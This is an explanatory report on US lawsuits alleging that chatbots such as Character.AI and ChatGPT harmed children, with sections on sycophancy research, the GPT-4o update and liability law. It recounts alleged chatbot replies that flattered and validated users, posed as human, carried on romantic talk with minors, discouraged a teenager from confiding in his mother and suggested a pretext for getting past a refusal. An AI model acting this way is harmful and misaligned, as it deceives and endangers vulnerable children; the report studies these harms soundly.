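# Harms to children from AI chatbots and the incentives to release them

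## The chatbots, the children who use them and the legal terms

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Since 2024, families and US states have sued the makers of Character.AI, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the chatbots that Meta runs on its social networks. The plaintiffs allege that these products contributed to suicides, self-harm, sexual exploitation and emotional dependence among minors. The suits also bear on the argument that the law gives companies an incentive to release chatbots hastily, because an early release brings users and investment straight away, while the company pays for any harm to children years later, if at all.

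### How a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the program generates each reply this way, without an employee or a script supplying the words, the same message can produce different replies, and a company cannot read everything its product will say before releasing it.

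The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

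### Why chatbots agree with their users

What users like can pull against the other signals, because people tend to like agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when this is inaccurate or harmful. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human approval makes it worse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the usual procedure people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to turn those choices into a number for any reply. Training then shifts the chatbot towards replies with high numbers. In the idealised case the shift follows a short rule:

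new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly the company trains the model toward higher reward. In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the base model would agree 30% of the time and correct the user 70% of the time. Suppose the raters' preference for agreement makes the exponential factor three times as large for agreeing replies as for correcting ones. The weights become 0.9 and 0.7, so the trained model agrees 56% of the time. If the base model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same bias would have raised that to about 3%.

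Shapira and colleagues prove the general result that agreement with false beliefs rises exactly when, among the replies the base model would have given, the agreeing ones tend to have larger weights. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tried. As in the second half of the invented case, the effect nearly vanishes where the base model is already highly confident in its answer. By that logic, it should be strongest on questions with no settled answer, which include much of what a lonely teenager might ask, such as "Was it my fault?" or "Would anyone miss me?"

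On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began to withdraw it on April 28. It said that the changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had reported before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The episode is unusually good evidence because OpenAI had no interest in inventing it, but the account is the company's own, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early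 assessment.

Training on approval does not fully explain sycophancy, however. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base model to finished release, on multiple-choice questions. Base models already shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. When the user objected to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, but every post-trained version dropped it more often. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones.

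If this holds for commercial products, some sycophancy comes from the pretraining text, while the habit of giving way in conversation comes from what companies do afterwards. That would matter in court, where plaintiffs need to point to a choice by the company. But the models were far smaller than ChatGPT, and earlier tests cited by Yao and colleagues gave conflicting results on how readily base models give way. Post-training also includes teaching models to imitate example answers, so the finding does not show that human ratings alone cause the habit. The multiple-choice tests also differ from a distressed teenager's conversation with a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use "sycophancy" more broadly, to cover emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and the avoidance of pushback. The lawsuits mostly concern sycophancy in this broader sense, and the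 laboratory measurements are indirect evidence of it.

### Personas, memory and long conversations

A persona is a character that the chatbot plays. The company or a user writes a description (a name, a temperament, a history with the user), and the program places it before the conversation, where it affects the probability of every token that follows. A model whose instructions describe a devoted girlfriend will reply like one. Such hidden text strongly affects a model's behavior. OpenAI edited the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation to moderate the behavior of its April update quickly, before it could restore the old model.

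A chatbot with memory stores details from earlier chats and uses them in later ones, so a reply can mention last week's quarrel or a dead pet. This makes the chatbot feel like an acquaintance to the user. OpenAI reported that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a general effect.

Long conversations also put pressure on the model. At each turn it takes in the conversation so far, up to a limit, including what the user has said about how hopeless or special things are and how the model replied. If the user sends three hundred gloomy messages, they make up most of that text. Studies that Yao and colleagues summarise found that chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions when challenged once, depending on the model and the wording, and drop more when challenged repeatedly over many turns. These experiments tested factual answers and not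 safeguards (measures meant to prevent harmful output or use, such as a refusal or a crisis message), but they make it plausible that safeguards could also weaken as a conversation grows.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose ones

Companion chatbots have a persona and are meant for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, is the main example in the lawsuits. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are meant for many uses, including homework and coding. This distinction describes what companies sell much better than it describes how children use the chatbots.

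The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, and the research firm Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 about AI and mental health. Twelve per cent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of that group had used tools not designed for the purpose. In a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, one child said "ChatGPT is my friend." OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. When a teenager spends an hour in the evening with a general-purpose chatbot that has a warm tone and a memory, it does much of what a companion chatbot does, even though it wasn't designed as one.

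*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 59% of American teenagers said they had ever used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI. Because ChatGPT reaches more teenagers, emotional use may involve more children there than on Character.AI, even if it is far rarer.

### How many children use chatbots

Pew surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 from September 25 to October 9, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 points for the whole sample. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. Older teenagers used them more (68% of those aged 15 to 17, against 57% of those aged 13 and 14). Character.AI drew different users from ChatGPT. In households earning less than $75,000, 14% of teenagers used Character.AI, twice the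 share in richer households. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same survey, lists finding information (57%) and schoolwork (54%) as the most common uses. Sixteen per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, surveyed from March 18 to 26, 2026. Two-thirds (67%) had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a second Common Sense survey, of 1,211 children in the same age range. It found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, with the share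 rising from 36% at age 9 to 55% at age 11 and 73% at age 13. EconoTimes' *67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried AI Chatbots* (2026) dates this second survey to April 29 to May 11, 2026. The nine-point difference among 9- to 12-year-olds probably reflects question wording and sampling variation rather than a fall in usage over six weeks, so the data for this age group support an estimate no more precise than "about half".

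Some surveys report higher numbers, which need careful interpretation. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% of some 5,500 students in a Jed Foundation survey had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds used it both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. The Jed Foundation ran the survey between October 2025 and April 2026 in 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programs, so the results do not represent the country. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from July 2025, put the share of US teenagers who had ever used a companion at 72%. That is more than the share who told Pew a few months later that they used any chatbot at all, so the two surveys must have measured different things.

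Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported in May 2026 that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI of some kind. Its *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) adds that 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". That is close to Pew's 12% for emotional support, though the questions differ. Around one in ten is a small share compared with overall use, but nationally it is still a great many children.

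### What the lawsuits allege

The complaints describe six main kinds of harm. At this stage they are allegations.

- Parents allege that chatbots encouraged a child's suicide or self-harm, or went on discussing it without steering the child to help.
- Families and states allege that chatbots held sexual or romantic conversations with minors.
- Plaintiffs allege that children became emotionally dependent on a chatbot and withdrew from their families.
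- Some suits concern false diagnoses or dangerous medical advice, which a child may have no means of checking.
- Others allege that a chatbot encouraged violence against other people, including a user's own parents.
- Companies also face claims that they collected children's personal data unlawfully. Federal law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects such data from a child under 13.

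Surveys give some idea of how often children come near such situations. Of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey who used AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Of those who had discussed feelings or problems, 39% said a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support. Among chatbot users, 17% had been shown or told something they felt "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age" (they were not asked what), and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. About a quarter of teenagers who used AI companions had shared personal information with one, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

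The survey evidence on dependence is mixed. Among children who use AI, 20% said a month without it would be hard, as did 42% of those who use it daily. But in the later Common Sense survey, only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. Most children seem to treat chatbots as a tool, though a few could still be seriously dependent on them. None of these surveys can show whether chatbot use causes distress or distressed children seek out chatbots.

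### The legal terms

Most of the families' claims rest on two branches of law. The first is negligence, which is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. In the opinion piece *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026), the policy director of an advocacy group, expects courts to require less of a small startup than of a large company with far greater resources.

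Strict product liability makes a seller responsible for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The chatbot suits usually allege a design defect, which is a flaw in how the company planned the product that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. A bottle shape that always cracks is a design defect, whereas a crack in a single bottle is a manufacturing defect. In many states the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible at acceptable cost, which makes strict liability for design defects less strict than the name suggests. The plaintiff must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

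If a user harmed by OpenAI's April 2025 update sued for negligence, the argument would be about the company's conduct, and whether a reasonable company would have launched the update after its testers said the model felt off. Under strict liability, the testers' comments would matter much less. The argument would be about whether a model so inclined to validate its users was unreasonably dangerous when another design was available. OpenAI was restoring the previous version three days after the launch, which suggests that another design was available.

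Failure to warn is the claim that a seller did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. When the user is a child, the warning may need to reach a parent, and many parents seem unaware that their child uses chatbots. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did.

Under either theory the plaintiff must also prove causation, which is often the hardest part of a suicide case. The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's product or conduct, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A company can point to other causes, such as an earlier illness, trouble at school or other people's failures. Courts have also traditionally tended to treat suicide as an independent act that relieves the defendant of responsibility,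 with exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person.

A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, can also bring a consumer-protection suit over unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising a product as safe for teenagers when it is not. The state usually does not have to prove that the practice injured a particular child. It can ask the court to impose a penalty for each violation and to order changes to the product.

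Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most legal claims over content provided by others. Lawyers disagree about whether it also protects a company whose own model generates the content.

The weight a claim deserves depends on how far the case has progressed. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which gives only the plaintiff's side. Chat logs quoted there may be genuine, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose the excerpts. The company usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. A ruling that lets the case proceed therefore does not decide whether the chatbot did what the parents allege. It does open the way to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, including the company's internal emails and test results.

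Many cases end in a settlement, a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claims, usually for money. Companies commonly admit no fault and keep the terms confidential, and the settlement sets no precedent for later cases. A verdict is a jury's decision after hearing the evidence from both sides. In most civil claims, the plaintiff wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. The judge can reduce the jury's award, and the loser can appeal, so the company may eventually pay much less than the reported award.

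## Character.AI: role-play companions and the Garcia lawsuit

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. The case led to an early and much-debated ruling on whether a chatbot can be a defective product, and the parties settled before a jury heard any evidence. Much of what the public knows about the app's early years comes from the court papers, several of which Garcia presented to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025).

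### How the app works

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had built chatbots at Google, founded Character Technologies in November 2021. They opened Character.AI to the public on the web about a year later and launched a phone app in May 2023. A user makes a character by writing a name, a description and a "definition", and can keep it private or share it with everyone. Users can also write a persona for themselves. In role-play the model writes what the character does as well as what it says, so a chat reads like a story in which the user is both co-author and main character. Because the model continues the text it is given, it will tend to carry on a romance that a 14-year-old has begun.

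Users write the characters' descriptions, but Garcia's complaint attributes most of the characters' behaviour to the company's programming and training data. This matters for Section 230 because a company could try to present the characters as its users' work.

Garcia also alleges that the company designed the characters to seem human. They stuttered and typed "Uhm", and an ellipsis appeared before their replies, as it does when a friend is typing. When asked, many insisted that they were real people, even though the chat screen carried a reminder that everything characters said was made up.

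The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. It was free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription gave faster replies and some exclusive content. It is easy to see why it attracted teenagers, who could talk at any hour to a favourite character from a series or game and decide what happened next. Garcia's lawyers, citing a business broadcast, said nearly two million people a day used it in 2023, for an average of two hours each, a figure that includes adults. Far fewer teenagers use Character.AI than ChatGPT, but someone who uses it for two hours a day has a lot of time in which a conversation could become harmful.

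### Why the founders left Google

At Google, Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. Garcia alleges that they asked Google to release it in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people take fluent language as a sign that someone means it.

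Shazeer gave his reasons in podcast interviews in early 2023, and later acknowledged in a deposition that he was the speaker. He said he wanted to "launch stuff" and that Google would "move too slow". At the new company, the attitude was "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". In another interview, he conceded that the technology "was not perfect" but said the company wanted to get it out and "let people use it however they want". He also said, probably half joking, that the product would "replace your mom" rather than replace Google.

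These remarks are good evidence that speed was a goal and that Google's caution was part of the reason for leaving. But a founder made them while promoting a startup, lawyers suing that founder selected them, and none of the quoted passages is about child safety. In a sworn August 2025 declaration, Shazeer said he started the company because he saw an opportunity to advance the generative AI industry.

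It is harder to establish what he knew about the risks. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on LaMDA that, according to Garcia's lawyers, named safety as the first challenge and called for guardrails against harmful suggestions. Most of his deposition answers on the subject are redacted in the public court papers. According to his declaration, the company had about 10 employees in the summer of 2022, shortly before the launch, and hired its general counsel only in the summer of 2023, after the phone app had come out. Although a team that small could build a popular product, it could hardly have monitored what the product told its users.

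### Sewell Setzer's ten months on the app

The judge who ruled on the case in May 2025 took the following allegations from Garcia's complaint, as the rules require at that stage, but no court has tested them.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on April 14, 2023. He tried various characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), but he mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. His mother says he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left the school basketball team and took out a paid subscription. Garcia recalled in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that his grades fell and his parents found him a tutor and a therapist. The therapist, who didn't know about the chatbot, diagnosed anxiety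 and a mood disorder and attributed Sewell's troubles to social media.

In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a single day without the Dany character and felt he had fallen in love with it. Their conversations were romantic, and some of his conversations on the app were sexual. In one conversation with Dany, he promised to keep living for her sake and told her not to hurt herself "either", which suggests that the character had just asked him not to hurt himself. The character then asked him to stay faithful and to ignore other women's interest in him. Both requests suit the devoted lover the model was playing, a role in which it could discourage him from harming himself and, a moment later, draw him further away from other people.

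On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and told the character he would come home to her. When he asked what she would say if he came right now, the character replied, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

That reply doesn't mention death, so a safeguard that scans single messages for alarming words would probably have missed it. A person who knew that Sewell had earlier confided suicidal thoughts might well have understood it. Garcia testified that the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. She has not seen his last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Her lawyers have read them and call one powerful evidence that the app contributed to his death.

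### What Garcia blamed and how the company answered

Garcia's complaint focuses on choices the company could have made differently. The company did not confirm users' ages, and it gave them no way to report a conversation or exclude indecent content. It let characters pose as licensed therapists, gave them human mannerisms and let them deny being machines. In her testimony, Garcia added sycophancy, a detailed memory and the encouragement of long conversations. Some of these choices, such as leaving out a report button, would have been easy to change. Others, such as the human manner, were much of what the company was selling, so it would have been harder for her to argue that a safer design was feasible.

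Character.AI at first declined to comment on the lawsuit, but it announced guardrails for children and suicide-prevention resources the day Garcia filed it, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. It later said it cared deeply about its users' safety. The announcement suggests that the company could have added such measures before Sewell's death. However, US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise delay making them.

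The company argued that Garcia had no claim even if her facts were right. It said that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such suits, that the app is a service and not a product, and that the company owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him. The defence also objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she regularly monitored her son's technology or read software warnings.

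### The Texas and Colorado families

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 over alleged harm to their children, both of whom survived. One family alleges that characters encouraged their 17-year-old son, who has autism, to harm himself and that, when he complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other family's daughter was 11 and had used the app since she was nine. Her family says it exposed her to sexual conversations that changed her behaviour.

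Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell's death. Her family filed *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* on September 15, 2025, according to Law360. They allege that she told a character she was thinking of suicide, and that the app kept the conversation going without directing her to help or alerting anyone.

The differences affect what each family would have had to prove. The Peraltas' complaint is largely about a missing response to a plain disclosure, and a company can build and test such a response. Garcia goes further and blames the romantic attachment itself. The Texas families did not face the traditional rule that treats suicide as an independent act, but they would have had to link a chatbot's words to changes in a living child, which usually have other possible explanations.

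A dispute over arbitration also delayed part of the Texas case. Many companies' terms of use send disputes to arbitration, a private procedure without a jury, and the judge paused one child's claims while an arbitrator considered whether such a clause applied. The arbitrator found that it did not, and the claims returned to court in October 2025, ten months after the families had sued (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

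### The ruling of May 2025

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the motions to dismiss Garcia's case and let nearly all of it go forward.

**Is the app a product?** Florida's strict liability rules don't define a product, but they give examples such as a car and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about online platforms. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from the app's design and not from any ideas it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product when a claim concerns defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not when it concerns "ideas or expressions within the app".

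Goldman, a law professor who often criticizes such suits, calls this division nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is a form of expression. This is persuasive for the human mannerisms, which consist of words, but much less so for a report button. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens that argument at least for sexual content.

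**Did the company owe Sewell a duty?** Under Florida law, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of Sewell. Conway instead relied on the rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control must take precautions. She held that Garcia had alleged that releasing the app itself created such a risk. This may be the most important part of the order for the argument about early release, because it ties the company's duty to the decision to launch.

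**Does the First Amendment bar the suit?** Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output is speech. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as courts have let a beer seller defend the rights of would-be customers, but it still had to show that the output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011. Conway replied that the company needed to explain how the two are alike, since games are protected because they communicate ideas. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case, in which Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI model.

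The judge left open whether the output is speech, although some press reports said she had ruled that it is not. The companies could have raised the question again after discovery, with evidence about how employees shape the model's output. Training would have been central to that argument, because if employees choose which replies to reward, the company can say that the output reflects human choices. The same evidence would also help a plaintiff who blames the company for the output.

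**Can Google be liable?** Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway allowed two theories against it. The first treats Google as the maker of a component, based on Garcia's allegations that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that the app depended on Google's computers. Shazeer later gave a conflicting account under oath, and a trial would have had to resolve the conflict. He said that the model contained no proprietary Google code or data, and that Character.AI got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023.

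The second theory is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway found that Google's internal reports on the dangers of LaMDA, if Garcia described them correctly, made actual knowledge plausible. She also found that Google had supplied computing services adapted to the startup's needs. Goldman objects that later corrections at either company could have resolved the 2021 concerns. He also fears the component theory could make any developer strictly liable for what others build on its model, which would discourage developers from sharing models.

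Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She postponed deciding whether a Florida court had power over the two founders, who had argued that it did not. She did not discuss Section 230 in her order. She also did not decide whether the app was defective, whether a warning would have changed anything or whether the app caused Sewell's death.

### The free-speech objection and the reply

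The company's lawyers had pointed to a long line of cases in which courts threw out suits against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes this argument and says "a mountain" of precedent supports it.

Two groups that defend civil liberties online, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected on behalf of users. In an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case), they urged higher courts to address the speech questions, including users' right to receive information from chatbots. That right matters beyond companion apps. If a chatbot's replies were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise the governor, and users would have a much weaker constitutional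 objection. The free-speech organisation FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new medium have long-lasting effects, so an appeals court should review this one at once.

Garcia's lawyers responded with two arguments, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). They said that predicted text is not speech, and that even if it were, the Constitution would not protect output of the kind that harmed Sewell. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that fluent sentences fall outside the First Amendment altogether.

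*AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025) turns a similar idea into a general rule. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would make a company liable for a chatbot's advice whenever a human would be liable for giving the same advice. The company would also have any free-speech defence that the human would have. This largely addresses the worry about censorship, since a chatbot could criticise a governor just as a person may.

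The difficulty is deciding which human to compare the chatbot with. Free-speech law almost completely protects a novelist who writes a dark love story, even if a reader comes to harm, but gives very little protection to an adult who privately sends a child sexual messages. Pressing a particular person towards suicide can also be a crime, even when done only with words. In 2019 the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had done this to her boyfriend by phone and text message, and rejected her free-speech defence. Sewell's chats were private, addressed to him alone and spread over ten months, which makes them look more like correspondence than a novel. But he was also writing the story, as a player does in a game, and no person at the company knew what the character was telling him. The case settled before an appeals court could decide between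 these comparisons.

### The settlement and the end of open-ended chat for minors

The parties reported the settlement in a court filing on January 7, 2026. It covered Garcia's claims against the company, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The agreements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including those of the Peraltas and the Texas families. In the Florida filing, the parties called their agreement a "mediated settlement in principle" and did not disclose the terms. The Florida settlement was still pending in late February, and an Orlando law firm was asking the court for a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

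By settling, the families avoided the risk of losing on causation or free speech, and the companies avoided a public trial. As a result, no jury has decided whether Character.AI contributed to a child's death. Other plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but it does not bind other courts because it is a single trial judge's decision. The settlement amounts are secret, so other companies cannot tell from these cases what releasing a similar chatbot might cost them.

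By then the company had already made a much larger change by ending open-ended chat for users under 18. It announced the change in late October 2025 and completed it by November 25. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters. The company also introduced age assurance, which estimates whether a user is a minor. The change came 13 months after Garcia sued and about two and a half years after the phone app launched. No court had ordered it. The lawsuits and the attention they drew very probably contributed, but regulators were also pressing the company, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

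### Kentucky and the other states

The day after the settlement filing, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies demanding stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output.

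Coleman alleges that the company advertised Character.AI as safe for young people, although minors who used it encountered manipulation, sexual messages and material about self-harm. He also accuses the company of collecting children's data without asking their parents. He says some characters came from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, programmes for children far below the app's minimum age, and that others called themselves psychologists or doctors. The company replied that it would continue to defend its technology and its commitment to user safety, according to the Kentucky radio station WKMS (2026).

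Kentucky wants an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the conduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Coleman says thousands of Kentuckians under 18 use the app. If the court counted one violation per minor, and there were 5,000 minors, the total would be $10 million, far less than the $2.7 billion deal that took the founders back to Google in 2024. If it counted each harmful conversation, the total could be many times higher. No ruling on the allegations had appeared by early December 2026.

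Several other states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's lawsuit. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general sent the court a notice demanding protections for children in any sale. The states criticized the under-18 restriction as voluntary and incomplete, and said a buyer could reverse it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice was not a lawsuit, and the states reserved the right to object later.

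The states' filings also contain the best available figures on how many children had accounts. The attorneys general, citing Kentucky's complaint, wrote that the company's records listed more than 21.6 million US accounts (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). More than 2.1 million of these, about one in ten, belonged to registered minors (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, press release from Oregon's justice department, 2026). This figure can overcount children, since one person can open several accounts and then abandon them, but it also misses some, since for most of the app's life a 12-year-old who typed in an adult's date of birth would have counted as an adult.

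## ChatGPT: the death of Adam Raine and the release of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, first used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for help with homework. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26. They link his death to OpenAI's decision to launch the model GPT-4o in May 2024. Their evidence for this link includes OpenAI's own documents, but parts of it are much weaker than they sound.

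### From homework to confidences

According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and California's driving rules. Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely and bored but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings with him. In December he wrote that when his anxiety got bad, he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT assured him that he was not alone and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining a way out.

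A kind adult could have written parts of these replies. The parents object that an adult would also have got Adam to a professional, whereas ChatGPT kept the conversation going. They allege that from January it answered his questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. Once in March, it resisted answering until Adam gave a harmless-sounding reason for asking. According to the parents, ChatGPT had suggested that kind of reason shortly before.

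Between March 22 and April 4, Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts and wrote that it was the only one who knew. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested that they "make this space the first place where someone actually sees you".

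This may be the most damaging exchange in the case because Adam said plainly that he wanted to be stopped, which makes ChatGPT's reply harder to blame on ambiguity than many of its other bad replies. His parents allege that in his last days the chatbot also offered to help him write a farewell letter and answered technical questions about his preparations while acknowledging what they were for.

Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told senators that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. According to his parents, his time on ChatGPT had grown from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March, and in his final weeks he sent more than 300 messages in a single day.

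### What the company's systems detected

OpenAI has software that estimates the probability that a message or picture belongs to a category such as violence or self-harm. Raine and Raine allege that it flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16.

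If these figures are right, a program detected the danger, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Both accounts can be true, because software can score every message without anyone reading the scores. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that no employee ignored a boy in danger, and the parents could argue that a careful company would have used the scores.

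According to Adam's parents, the software also scored his last photograph, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk, although they quote OpenAI's documentation as reporting accuracy of up to 99.8%. A program that judges one picture at a time can miss a risk that months of messages would have made obvious.

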